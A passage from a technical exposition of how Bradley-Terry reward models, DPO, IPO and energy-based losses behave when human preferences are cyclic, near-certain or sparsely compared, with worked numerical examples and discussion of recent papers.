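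Scores that rank A, B, C in that order predict the labels more accurately than equal scores do. They agree with two of the three majorities and therefore with 5/9 of labels (about 56%), while equal scores agree with 50% if a tie counts as half a correct prediction. But they order the third pair against the majority, and the increase in loss on that pair outweighs the decrease on the other two unless the score differences are negligible.

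### A majority favourite that comes second

The following example is adapted from Siththaranjan and colleagues. Response A has a value of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the other 40%. Response B has a value of 3 for 95% of people and 1 for the remaining 5%, all of whom are among the 40% who get no value from A. Response C has a value of 2 for everyone. If people always choose the response they value more, A beats each of B and C with probability 0.6, and B beats C with probability 0.95. A also has the highest average value, at 6, compared with 2.9 for B and 2 for C.

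If labellers compare all three pairs equally often, the win totals over one comparison of each pair are:

- A: 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.20
- B: 0.4 + 0.95 = 1.35
- C: 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.45

B has the highest total, so it must get the highest score. Starting from equal strengths, one step of Zermelo's method gives scores of 0.98, 1.10 and 0 for A, B and C. The second step gives 1.13, 1.30 and 0, and the scores converge to about 1.13, 1.35 and 0.

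| Comparison | True probability | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.600 | 0.444 |
| A over C | 0.600 | 0.756 |
| B over C | 0.950 | 0.794 |

All three predictions are off by 0.156. With three responses and equal weights, the errors must be the same size. If the model predicts too few wins for A against B, it must predict too many for A against C by the same amount, because A's predicted total has to match its observed total. The same reasoning applies to B and C. Here the error is large enough that the model predicts the opposite majority between A and B from the one in the data.

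The excess loss is 0.069 per compared pair. Forcing A and B to have the same score would raise it only to 0.072. The order of the two best responses therefore depends on a difference in loss of about 0.003.

A response that beats every other by a majority is called a *Condorcet winner*. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists failure to select a Condorcet winner among the known defects that RLHF inherits from Borda's rule. The same mechanism put red above blue in the earlier example with five people and three colours. However, a Condorcet winner can never come last, because it wins more than half its comparisons on average, and the average over all responses is exactly half. Similarly, a response that loses to every other by a majority can never come first.

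Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that labellers can gain by misreporting their preferences, because C affects the order of A and B. In this example, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C. If a little over a quarter of them falsely chose C over B, labellers would choose B over C less than 80% of the time. B's total would fall below 1.20, and A would come first.

Other ways of turning the same probabilities into scores can give a different winner. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026), a paper about ranking language models on leaderboards, describes several. One chooses the scores whose differences come closest to the log-odds in squared error. In the example, it gives A 1.39, B 1.96 and C 0, an even bigger lead for B, because the log-odds of a 95% preference are so large. Another method, *rank centrality*, is based on an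 imaginary rater who moves from response to response, picking each next one in proportion to how often it is preferred to the current one. Each response's score is the share of time the rater spends at it. In the paper's version, A comes first with 41%, followed by B with 35% and C with 23%. The squared-error method returns the same scores as the Bradley-Terry loss when preferences are representable, but when they are not, the choice of method also determines what the ranking measures.

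### How the choice of pairs changes the ranking

The weights w(A, B) depend on how developers collect the data, and changing them can change the order of the scores. Suppose labellers compare A with B k times as often as they compare each of the other two pairs, while their preferences stay the same:

| k | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Fitted probability of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
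| 1 | 1.13 | 1.35 | 0 | 0.444 |
| 1.75 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.08 | 0 | 0.580 |

A larger k increases the loss from an error on A and B, so the fit shifts error to the other two pairs. A ranks first when k exceeds 1.75. At k = 10, the prediction for A over B is within 0.02 of the truth, but the predictions for the other two pairs are each off by 0.20. The labellers' preferences are identical in all three rows, so the order of A and B depends on the sampling plan. If C were left out, A would score 0.41 above B.

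Developers often have a model write two responses to each prompt and use them as the pair to compare. If the two are independent draws, each response is compared with others drawn from the model's own distribution, and Shirali and colleagues show that the fitted scores then rank responses by average win rate against that distribution. They prove this for DPO's implicit reward, and the same argument covers reward models. In the example, if the model writes A and B equally often, B comes first when C makes up more than two ninths of the responses, and A comes first when C makes up less. So if the model improves and writes C less often, new comparisons from the same labellers could reverse the ranking of A and B.

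A small change in how often each response appears as an opponent can change which response gets the highest fitted score. Shirali and colleagues describe two equally common types of people who score three responses at (6, 1, 4) and (3, 9, 4) and choose by the Bradley-Terry model. The first two responses are equally likely to be opponents. If the third makes up 2% of opponents, the second response gets the highest fitted score, which is the right result if the aim is to find the highest average score. If the third makes up 4%, the first response moves ahead of the second. In the survey about electric vehicles, shifting a fifth of the opponents' probability between answers changed which answer came first. More labels would not prevent these reversals, since the calculations already assume unlimited data.

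Raw win rates are not comparable when responses face different opponents, and one of the Bradley-Terry model's main advantages is that it adjusts for opponents' strength. Suppose A, B and C have true scores of 2, 1 and −1. A meets only B, while B meets C nine times as often as it meets A. A wins 73% of its comparisons and B wins 82%, but the fitted scores correctly put A first. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) also notes that when labellers skip some pairs, rankings by win rate and by score can differ even if the model is exactly right. The choice of pairs affects how precisely a finite dataset determines the scores and, if the model cannot represent the preferences, also what the scores converge to.

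### How large the excess loss can be

Wills and colleagues relate the smallest possible excess loss to the cycle sums. Draw three responses to a prompt independently from the distribution that supplies the comparisons, and let I be the average square of their cycle sum. If the scores are unrestricted, then

smallest excess loss ≤ I/24

If every true and every predicted probability also lies strictly between some δ and 1 − δ, then

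smallest excess loss ≥ δ² × I/6

Both bounds assume that the two responses in each comparison are independent draws from the same distribution.

The first of the proof's three steps concerns a single pair. The loss, as a function of the predicted log-odds, is smallest at the true log-odds. Its second derivative is q(1 − q), which is at most 1/4, so an error of e in the log-odds adds at most e²/8 to the loss. If q stays between δ and 1 − δ, the second derivative is at least δ(1 − δ), which is more than δ², so the error adds at least δ²e²/2.

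The second step finds the score differences closest to the true log-odds in squared error. These are the differences between the responses' average log-odds against a random opponent. The third step shows that the remaining average squared error is exactly I/3. The errors average to zero for each response, so when we square the cycle sum of three random responses, the products of different errors average to zero and only the three squared errors remain. Multiplying I/3 by 1/8 gives the upper bound, and multiplying by δ²/2 gives the lower bound.

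The cycle with probability 2/3 on each pair provides a check on the bound. If A, B and C are equally likely and drawn with replacement, three draws are all different with probability 2/9. The cycle sum is then 2.079 or −2.079, and its square is 4.324. If any response repeats, the cycle sum is zero. Averaging the squares gives I = 0.961, and so an upper bound of 0.040 on the average excess loss. The true average is 0.038, because two draws differ with probability 2/3 and the excess loss is 0.057 when they do.

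In the lower bound, δ can take any value below 1/3, which gives a bound of nearly 0.018. Keeping δ(1 − δ) in the first step of the proof, instead of replacing it with δ², raises this to nearly 0.036, which almost equals the upper bound.

The upper and lower bounds are much further apart when some preferences are strong. For the probabilities 0.6, 0.6 and 0.95, the cycle sum is 2.944 and I is 1.93. The true excess loss is 0.046 and the upper bound is 0.080, but the published lower bound is only about 0.0008, because δ must be below 0.05. The sharper constant raises the lower bound only to 0.015. As preferences approach certainty, a large cycle sum therefore becomes a less reliable guide to the size of the excess loss.

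### Why a larger network does not help

The excess loss in these examples is the minimum over all possible scores, so a neural network that gives each response one score can approach it but can't go below it. Wills and colleagues prove an upper bound on the excess loss for a common type of network. The bound has three parts. The first is the error in approximating the best scores, which shrinks towards zero as the network becomes deeper and wider. The second comes from having a limited number of labels. The third is I/24, which depends only on the preferences and the distribution of responses. They also prove that if the network's scores are capped and the preferences stay away from 0 and 1, the excess loss can't fall below δ²I/6, whatever the size of the network.

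A larger network can still improve a reward model that was too small to recognise what makes a response good. But once the network is large enough, the loss stops falling at the sum of the label entropy and the excess loss. With one label per pair, a developer can't separate the two. A final loss of 0.60 could come from labellers whose disagreements the scores describe perfectly, or from more consistent labellers whose preferences no scores fit. A developer could distinguish these cases by collecting repeated labels on the same pairs and using them to measure the entropy.

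### Whether a correct ordering is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, a property they call *order consistency*, because developers use the model to find good responses. Its probabilities don't have to be accurate. Image classifiers, for example, are often overconfident but still useful, because people mainly care whether the top label is correct. Likewise, if a developer samples 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leads to the same choice.

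The argument assumes that each response has a true score and that labellers are more likely to pick the better response when the gap between the true scores is larger. Under this assumption, the win-rate result supports Sun and colleagues' conclusion. A response with a higher true score does better against every opponent, so it has a higher average win rate and, if labellers compare all pairs equally often, a higher fitted score. For example, if labellers follow Thurstone's model, no Bradley-Terry scores reproduce their preferences exactly, but the fitted scores still rank the responses correctly.

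The fitted scores also agree with every majority under strong stochastic transitivity, even without a true score. This rule implies that if A beats B more than half the time, A does at least as well as B against every third response. A then has the higher average win rate, and so gets the higher fitted score.

The example with probabilities 0.6, 0.6 and 0.95 fails this test. If the true order is A, B, C, the gap between A and C is larger than the gap between B and C, so labellers should be more reliable on A and C. But they choose A over C 60% of the time and B over C 95% of the time. The true order can't be B, A, C either, because a majority prefers A to B. No true scores fit the assumption, so the argument doesn't apply.

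The order A, B, C still agrees with every majority. It would predict 71.7% of labels correctly, the most any predictor could. The scores that minimise the loss put B first and predict only 65% correctly. A developer who samples many responses and keeps the one with the highest score would select B, even though 60% of people prefer A. Sun and colleagues' reply is therefore right about errors in the shape of the curve, but it doesn't cover preferences whose strength depends on which two responses are compared.

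Their formal guarantee, that a model which agrees with the labels often enough will mostly agree with the true order too, also requires agreement on more than 85% of labels. If two labellers agree with each other only 73% of the time, as in the data for InstructGPT, no model can match a single labeller's choices more than about 84% of the time. The guarantee therefore can't apply to labels like these, however good the reward model is.

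Wills and colleagues prove a more general link between loss and order. Compared with the best possible predictor, a model loses at most

√(2 × excess loss)

in accuracy. This holds for any preferences, but the guarantee is weak when the excess loss can't be brought close to zero. With A, B and C drawn with replacement in the example, the formula allows a drop in accuracy of 30 percentage points, while the actual drop is 4.4.

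Mohri and Zhong (2026) give a more pessimistic result in *Mind the Gap*. In their example, labellers always prefer one of two near-synonymous responses, but every network in a given class must give the two almost the same score. A network that scores them equally has nearly the lowest loss in its class, yet it fails to rank them. Near-minimal loss within the class therefore guarantees nothing about the order. This is consistent with the bound of Wills and colleagues, who measure loss against a predictor that knows the true probabilities. By that standard, every network in the example has a high excess loss. Mohri and Zhong propose requiring a minimum gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, with a smaller gap when their meanings are similar. But their analysis also assumes one score per response.

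Even a perfect ordering is not enough for RLHF with a KL penalty, because the best policy under that objective also depends on the sizes of the scores. This policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by exp(r/β), where r is the response's score and β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to sum to 1. With β = 1 and three responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Halving the scores keeps the same order but changes the probabilities to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19.

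A small β also magnifies small errors in the scores. Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference policy writes A and B equally often. If labellers compare all pairs equally often, B's score is 0.22 higher than A's, and the best policy writes B about nine times as often as A. If they compare A with B ten times as often as the other pairs, A's score is 0.32 higher than B's, and the best policy writes A about 25 times as often as B.

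## Preferences that are certain and responses that are never compared

The results on the fitted scores assumed that every preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1 and that comparisons link all the responses. If some preferences are certain, the Bradley-Terry loss may have no minimum at finite scores. If the comparisons don't link all the responses, the loss has many minima, which give different predictions for pairs of unlinked responses. Most preference datasets for language models have both problems.

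### When a finite fit exists

Suppose labellers always choose A over B. The loss on this pair is 0.313 when A's score is 1 higher than B's, 0.0067 when it is 5 higher and 0.000045 when it is 10 higher. Every increase in the gap lowers the loss, so no finite gap minimises it. Gradient descent widens the gap ever more slowly, because the slope of the loss shrinks roughly as exp(−gap). Widening the gap by one more unit takes nearly three times as many steps as the unit before, and the final gap depends on when the developer stops training.

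L. R. Ford gave the classical condition for a unique finite fit in a 1957 paper, and Hunter (2004) explains it in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*. For every split of the responses into two groups, each group must contain a response that beats some response in the other at least once. If no comparison pairs a response from one group with a response from the other, the data don't determine how the two groups' scores relate. If one group wins every comparison with the other, raising all its scores by the same amount always lowers the loss. The condition is equivalent to having a chain of wins from every response to every other, which Zermelo's method needs to converge.

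In an example with four responses and eight labels, A beats B three times and loses once, and C has the same record against D. The table shows what happens as labellers add comparisons between responses from different pairs.

| Added labels | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Score of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | b + 1.10 | b | c | c − 1.10 |
| B beats C | b + 1.10 | b | c | c − 1.10 |
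| B beats C, C beats B | 1.10 | 0 | 0 | −1.10 |
| B beats C, D beats A | 0.41 | 0 | 0.41 | 0 |

With no added labels, b and c can take any values, so the data don't show whether A is better than D. If B beats C and never loses to it, the loss keeps falling as b − c grows, so the scores in that row are a limit that training never reaches. If C also beats B, the fit is finite and unique, but it can still depend heavily on a single label. The last two datasets differ in only one of their ten labels, yet the gap between A and D is 2.20 in one and 0.41 in the other.

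### Why language-model data rarely meet the condition

With one label per pair, the observed share of wins is always 0 or 1, however divided people are. Adding a few more labels doesn't reliably fix this. If labellers choose A over B 80% of the time, three labels on the pair will all agree 52% of the time.

In the typical dataset that Sun and colleagues describe, each response also takes part in only one comparison. If every response had its own score, training could push the loss towards zero by widening the gap between the scores in each pair without limit. Collecting rankings doesn't help. When Ouyang and colleagues split a ranking of nine responses into 36 pairs, the top response won all eight of its comparisons. With three or more responses to a prompt and one label per pair, Ford's condition holds only if the labels contradict one another, so that some chain of wins leads from the worst-placed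 response back to the best.

A reward model computes scores from features shared across responses, which can keep the fitted scores finite. If longer responses win on some prompts and lose on others, the best weight on length may be finite. But if some setting of the last layer's weights scores every winner above its loser, scaling those weights up always lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimize it. With 4,096 features, such a setting exists for any 4,096 pairs whose feature differences are linearly independent. Training the other layers too makes such a fit easier to reach. The gaps between winners' and losers' scores then depend on when training stops and on any penalty for large scores.

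Missing comparisons matter only between responses to the same prompt, because the policy for a prompt depends only on the differences between those responses' scores. The scores of the many responses that no labeller has seen depend entirely on how the network generalises.

### Margin and connectivity

Some datasets determine the scores only poorly, a case between a unique fit and a completely undetermined one. Pukdee and colleagues identify two quantities that govern how much data a developer needs to recover a target set of scores. One is the *margin* of a pair, which is the gap between its two target scores. The model orders a pair correctly if the error in the fitted gap is smaller than the margin, so it can order pairs with large margins correctly despite large errors.

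*Connectivity* measures how well the compared pairs constrain the other responses. Let f and g be two score functions that the network could represent. Connectivity is the smallest value, over all choices of f and g, of

average squared difference between f's and g's gaps on compared pairs / variance of f − g over test responses

Connectivity is zero if two functions can agree on every compared pair and still disagree about the test responses. For a finite list of m responses, each with its own score, it equals m times the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian, a matrix that records how often labellers compare each pair. With four responses, connectivity is 2.67 if labellers compare all six pairs equally often, and 0.78 if they compare only A with B, B with C and C with D equally often. If only 1% of the comparisons in that chain are between B and C, connectivity falls to 0.04, and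 if none are, it is zero.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that the average squared error in the fitted gaps is at most a constant times

(complexity of the network's score functions + sampling error) / (c × connectivity)

The sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels. The factor c is σ(2B)(1 − σ(2B)), where B is a cap on the size of the scores. It is 0.018 for B = 2 and 0.000045 for B = 5, so the guarantee weakens rapidly as a higher cap allows preferences closer to certainty. A second bound holds for any threshold k: the share of test pairs in the right order is at least the share with a margin of k or more, minus a term proportional to 1/(k² × connectivity).

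Experiments tested these ideas on synthetic data with known target scores. A small neural network assigned scores to 16 items, and a second network with the same architecture learned from comparisons. Losers were at first drawn uniformly at random, and winners came from a distribution chosen to make the Bradley-Terry model exactly right.

In one experiment, Pukdee and colleagues kept the order of the items but spaced their scores evenly, which enlarged the smallest margins. This raised accuracy substantially when there were few comparisons, most of all on the closest pairs, but the gain shrank as they added data. In another experiment, they varied how often high-scoring items appeared as losers. Very easy and very hard losers both reduced connectivity. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy, as one would expect from a bound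 on the worst case.

A third experiment multiplied all the target scores by a constant. Larger constants widened the margins but lowered connectivity, since nearly all winners then came from the few best items. Choosing the losers to maximise connectivity improved accuracy only when the constant was large, not when the margins were tiny. Strong preferences therefore make pairs easier to order but can leave the comparisons poorly connected. Pukdee and colleagues acknowledge that developers can't easily use this to design a dataset, because calculating the margins requires the scores they are trying to learn.

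### How near-certain preferences affect other predictions

Even when every probability is below 1, predictions can be unstable. Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, study what a Bradley-Terry model predicts for A against B when labellers have compared each only with C. Write p for the probability of A over C and q for the probability of C over B. The predicted probability of A over B changes with p at the rate

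q(1 − q) / (p + q − 2pq − 1)²

In their example, p is 0.99 and q is 0.02, so A and B both almost always beat C. The rate is then about 22, meaning that a small error in p produces an error about 22 times as large in the prediction for A over B. The model should predict 0.67. If training gives a p of 0.9801 instead, it predicts 0.50, and if training gives 0.9999, it predicts 0.995. (The paper prints 0.96 for the last figure, but its own formula gives 0.995.)

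Probabilities of 0.9801 and 0.9999 differ by only two percentage points, but their log-odds differ by 5.3. Labels are rarely enough to tell them apart. If A beats C 98% of the time, there is a 13% chance that A wins all of 100 comparisons, and the fitted gap between A and C is then infinite. Comparing two good responses only with an obviously bad one therefore reveals little about which of the two is better.

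The instability occurs in only a small range of cases. The rate exceeds 2 for 7.4% of all combinations of p and q, and exceeds 10 for 0.3%. How much the instability matters depends on how often developers pair good responses with poor ones. Xu and Kankanhalli prove a similar result for any smooth increasing curve used instead of the logistic, so switching to Thurstone's model would not remove the instability.

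Xu and Kankanhalli also looked for the effect in a language model, using DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on made-up preferences between dogs, cats and birds. In the data, one animal beat a second in 99% of their comparisons, the second beat the third at a rate that varied from 0 to 1, and the first and third were never compared. Comparatively small changes in that rate sometimes made the trained model's preferences jump from near 0 to near 1. Not all the jumps occurred where the formula predicts them, which Xu and Kankanhalli suggest may be due to the model's existing biases and to difficulties in optimisation. The experiment shows that preferences learned through DPO can be unstable, but it is weak evidence that the formula explains why.

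Xu and Kankanhalli suggest either weakening near-certain preferences or collecting rankings of three or more responses, for which they prove that the sensitive region is smaller. But their proof concerns the probability of a whole ranking, so it doesn't directly compare how well pairwise comparisons and longer rankings predict the preference within a single pair. A single ranking of the responses to a prompt also has no finite fit.

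### What a certain preference does to DPO

For two responses with fitted scores r_A and r_B, the best policy under DPO, as under RLHF, satisfies

π(B) / π(A) = π_ref(B) / π_ref(A) × exp(−(r_A − r_B)/β)

If A always beats B, the gap r_A − r_B is infinite and the right-hand side is zero. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that this holds for every positive β, so the penalty for departing from the reference policy has no effect on the result, however strong it is. Even if people choose A only 80% of the time, the optimal policy never writes B when the few labels on the pair all favour A.

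Actual training stops at a finite gap between the implicit rewards, so β still matters. If training stops when the gap is 5, the odds of writing A rather than B have risen by a factor of 148 with β = 1, and by about 5 × 10²¹ with β = 0.1. But the outcome also depends on when training stops.

Standard RLHF has the same optimum in theory, but Azar and colleagues argue that it is more robust in practice because the reward model underfits. Developers regularise the reward model, so it never reaches the infinite scores that would fit the labels exactly, and the policy trained on its finite scores stays closer to the reference policy. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) gives some support for this argument. Its controlled experiments found that an explicit preference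 model was a key reason why iterative versions of DPO outperform the version that trains once on a fixed dataset. Zhang's method first fits such a model and then distils it into the policy, which gives a tighter theoretical bound on generalisation than DPO on hard labels.

A simpler remedy treats each label as possibly wrong. Conservative DPO, whose formula appears in *Would I Lie To You?* (2024), gives weight 1 − ε to the ordinary loss and ε to the loss with winner and loser swapped. For a unanimous pair, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability that the winner is preferred equals 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1, the implicit rewards end up 2.20 apart instead of infinitely far apart.

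### Deriving IPO

Azar and colleagues instead change the objective. Their general form maximises

average of Ψ( p(y over y′) ) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

where y comes from the policy, y′ comes from a fixed distribution μ that supplies the comparisons, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If Ψ is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the average for a response y is r(y) minus the mean score under μ. The mean is a constant, so the objective is the same as in RLHF and DPO.

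The log-odds have no upper limit, which is where the trouble with certain preferences arises. They also reward tiny improvements near certainty. Raising a preference probability from 0.990 to 0.993 gains as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.6. Azar and colleagues therefore set Ψ(p) = p, which gives *identity preference optimisation* (IPO). The average is now the policy's win rate against μ. Writing w(y) for the average win rate of response y, the best policy is proportional to

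π_ref(y) × exp( w(y)/β )

Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so training can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most exp(1/β).

To train this policy without reinforcement learning, Azar and colleagues first write the solution as a condition on pairs. Let

h(y, y′) = log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) − log( π(y′)/π_ref(y′) )

The best policy satisfies h(y, y′) = (w(y) − w(y′))/β for every pair, so it minimises the average of

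( h(y, y′) − (w(y) − w(y′))/β )²

A developer doesn't know the win rates, but if y and y′ are independent draws from μ, the developer can replace w(y) − w(y′) with a single label I, equal to 1 if y wins and 0 if it loses. This changes the loss only by a constant. To see why, write u(y) for log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), so that h = u(y) − u(y′). The policy and the preferences appear together only in terms that multiply h by the label or by the difference in win rates. Both products have the same average, that of (2w(y) − 1) × u(y), because the win rates average to one half.

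Each comparison counts once in each direction. With the winner listed first, it contributes (h − 1/β)², and with the loser listed first it contributes h². The average of the two is, up to a constant,

( h(winner, loser) − 1/(2β) )²

This is the IPO loss, which starts to rise once the gap between winner and loser passes 1/(2β), whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

Azar and colleagues illustrate the difference with two responses, a uniform reference policy, and a uniform μ. If A always beats B, A's average win rate is 0.75, since half of its comparisons are with itself and each of those counts as half a win. B's is 0.25, so the IPO policy generates A with probability σ(0.5/β). The table adds the case in which A wins 80% of the time.

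| β | DPO, A always wins | IPO, A always wins | DPO, A wins 80% | IPO, A wins 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.999999 | 0.953 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.622 | 0.800 | 0.574 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.512 | 0.535 | 0.507 |

They also trained small policies on three labels: A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. DPO moved all the probability to A at every value of β they tried. The exact IPO solution gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23 with β = 1, and 0.964, 0.034 and 0.001 with β = 0.1. If a response never wins a comparison, DPO drives its probability to zero, while IPO keeps it positive.

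### The limits that IPO keeps

IPO does not assume the Bradley-Terry model is correct, but it still reduces each response to one number, w(y). It therefore can't distinguish a symmetric preference cycle from indifference either. In both cases, if μ is uniform, all the win rates are one half and the IPO policy is the reference policy.

If the two responses in each comparison are independent draws from μ, IPO ranks responses in the same order as DPO, because both follow the average win rate. In the earlier example, where the majority favourite comes second, IPO therefore also favours B over A, but less strongly. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, a model trained with IPO produces B 1.6 times as often as A, compared with about nine times for DPO. As with DPO, changing how often C appears as an opponent can reverse the order.

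Azar and colleagues report an example with four responses in which IPO picks the response that beats each of the others 75% of the time, while DPO picks one that beats a single rival 99% of the time. If all pairs were equally common, the exact minimisers of the two losses would not differ in this way. The response that IPO picks has an average win rate of 0.69, against 0.50 for the other, so the DPO loss would also rank it first. The reported difference must come from how they sampled the data or ran the training.

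A bounded gap can still be very large. With one pair per prompt and β = 0.1, the target 1/(2β) is 5, which multiplies the odds of the winner by 148. With β = 0.01, the target is 50. Every pair has the same target, whether the labeller found the choice obvious or was almost indifferent. Only shared features or repeated labels can distinguish these cases.

Missing comparisons are a problem for IPO too. Azar and colleagues prove that the IPO loss has a unique minimum if μ and the reference policy give positive probability to the same responses. The loss is quadratic in the logarithms of the policy's probabilities, and the only way to change these logarithms without changing the loss is to add the same constant to all of them, which is impossible because the probabilities must sum to one. If μ never produces some response that the reference policy can produce, the loss has infinitely many minima.

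### The energy-based alternative

In *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object to DPO mainly because of missing comparisons. RLHF's objective has exactly one best policy, while the DPO loss can have many minimisers, and only one of them is that policy.

Suppose the reference policy is uniform over A, B and C, β is 1, and labellers choose A over B 75% of the time but never see C. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of π(A) to π(B) and is lowest when that ratio is 3. The policies (0.75, 0.25, 0), (0.50, 0.17, 0.33) and (0.03, 0.01, 0.96) all have this ratio, so they all minimise the loss. In general, one can change the probability of a response that never appears in the data and rescale all the others by a common factor without changing the loss. A language model can write an unlimited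 number of texts, so almost none of them appear in the data. The policy that training reaches depends on where it starts and on how the network generalises.

Hong and colleagues propose to model the probability that a response is preferred to every other possible text:

p(y is best) = exp(r(y)) / the sum of exp(r(y′)) over all texts y′

This is an *energy-based model*, which gives each item a probability proportional to the exponential of a learned score r, where −r corresponds to energy in physics. The full distribution determines every score up to a constant, so maximum likelihood has a unique solution. The proof assumes that people could consider only finitely many texts best and that the true score of all other texts tends to minus infinity.

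The formula is Luce's choice rule applied to the set of all texts. It gives each response a single score, so it cannot represent cyclic preferences or preference strengths that depend on how similar the responses are. The energy-based model's advantage in uniqueness also comes largely from different starting assumptions. That model starts from the probability that each text is the best, while the objection to Bradley-Terry concerns data with missing responses. The Bradley-Terry fit is also unique when the set of responses is finite, no pairs are missing and no preferences are certain.

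No one can compute a sum over all texts, so Hong and colleagues approximate it with a loss they call *energy preference alignment* (EPA). For one labelled pair it is

−log( exp(r_winner) / ( exp(r_winner) + exp(r_loser) + the sum of exp(r_k) over mismatched responses k ) )

where r is the implicit reward. The mismatched responses are answers to other prompts in the same training batch, which cost nothing to collect and which hardly anyone would prefer. Without them, the formula is the DPO loss. Adding them pushes down the probability of irrelevant text, which ordinary DPO leaves unconstrained. However, with one fixed winner per prompt, the EPA loss also keeps falling as the winner's score rises, so it doesn't solve the problem of certain preferences.

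Hong and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 labelled four responses per prompt. Most methods used a common version of the dataset with one pair per prompt, in which the winner is the best of the four responses. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often GPT-4 Turbo prefers a model's answer to its own, and the results here are corrected for length.

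| Method | Responses per prompt | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | 8.2% | 6.44 |
| IPO | 2 | 13.0% | 7.31 |
| DPO | 2 | 17.4% | 7.55 |
| EPA | 2 | 19.2% | 7.71 |
| DPO with a fixed margin | 2 | 22.3% | 7.67 |
| EPA with a fixed margin | 2 | 23.0% | 7.68 |
| DPO for rankings | 4 | 16.0% | 7.57 |
| EPA | 4 | 22.0% | 7.58 |

EPA beat DPO on both benchmarks and overfitted more slowly. DPO's MT-Bench score fell quickly after the first pass through the data, while EPA's peaked at the end of the second. With mismatched responses but no real loser, EPA scored only 9.4% on AlpacaEval, so mismatched responses work as a supplement to ordinary comparisons, not a replacement. Too many of them can also lower the score. With one real loser and six mismatched responses, EPA scored 16.6%, below DPO.

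These results support adding mismatched responses more clearly than they support the theory of unique solutions. With a fixed margin, which requires a larger gap between winner and loser, DPO scored higher on AlpacaEval than plain EPA and only 0.7 points lower than EPA with a margin. The comparison with IPO is also hard to interpret, because the main experiments fixed β at 0.01 for every method. At that setting, IPO's target log-ratio gap is 50, so it provides little of the restraint that Azar and colleagues designed it to provide. EPA also uses more computation and memory than DPO, which Hong and colleagues describe as a major handicap.

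## How far real preference data depart from the model

Testing the Bradley-Terry model requires at least three responses to the same prompt and many labels on every pair of them. Few preference datasets meet these requirements, so most measurements come from gambles, jokes, moral dilemmas and language models used as judges. The departures range from strong cycles in a few selected people to differences that are hard to tell from noise.

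### What a test needs

If each prompt has only one pair of responses, the Bradley-Terry model can fit any preference probability. If a prompt has three responses and each pair is labelled once, the labels often form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) even when the model holds. For example, a labeller who tosses a fair coin for each pair fits the model exactly, with equal scores for all three responses. Yet two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so a quarter of triples will be cyclic on average. Kendall and Smith worked out this baseline for larger sets, as *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) recounts. Ten responses contain 120 triples, and coin tosses make 30 of them cyclic on average, with a standard deviation of 4.7.

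Taking the majority of several labels does not remove the problem. If three responses are equally good and each pair gets an odd number of labels, the majority is equally likely to favor either response in a pair, so a quarter of such triples will form a majority cycle, however many labels the developer collects.

Labellers with a firm ranking also produce some cycles by mistake. Suppose a labeller picks the higher-ranked response with the same probability q on every pair. Three single labels then form a cycle with probability

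q²(1 − q) + q(1 − q)² = q(1 − q)

If a labeller has a fixed ranking but misjudges each pair independently with probability q, two judgments of the same pair differ with probability 2q(1 − q). Judgments of the three pairs in a triple form a cycle with probability q(1 − q), so noise alone produces cycles at half the rate at which labellers reverse their own choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. At that rate, roughly 16% of triples would be cyclic even if every participant had a fixed ranking.

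Most statistical tests assume that preferences are ordered and look for evidence against this, so a dataset too small to reveal a cycle passes. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) instead assumes that some triple has no consistent majority ranking, and concludes that the preferences are ordered only if the labels provide enough evidence to reject that assumption. With three responses and a 60–40 split on every pair, Toyoda's formula requires about 105 labels per pair at the 5% significance level. With a 70–30 split, it requires 26. Passing the test establishes only that a majority ranking exists, and the cycle sums can still be far from zero.

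Even studies that collect repeated labels often skip the pairs needed to test the model. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026) had six people judge 120 pairs of answers and kept the labels of five. They arranged the six answers to each of 20 prompts in a circle and paired each answer only with its two neighbours. This design suited their comparison of human and automated judges, but it meant that annotators never compared all three pairs in any set of three answers. The only loop for each prompt is the full circle of six, and with five labels per pair, its cycle sum would have a standard error of at least 2.2.

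### Cycles in one person's choices

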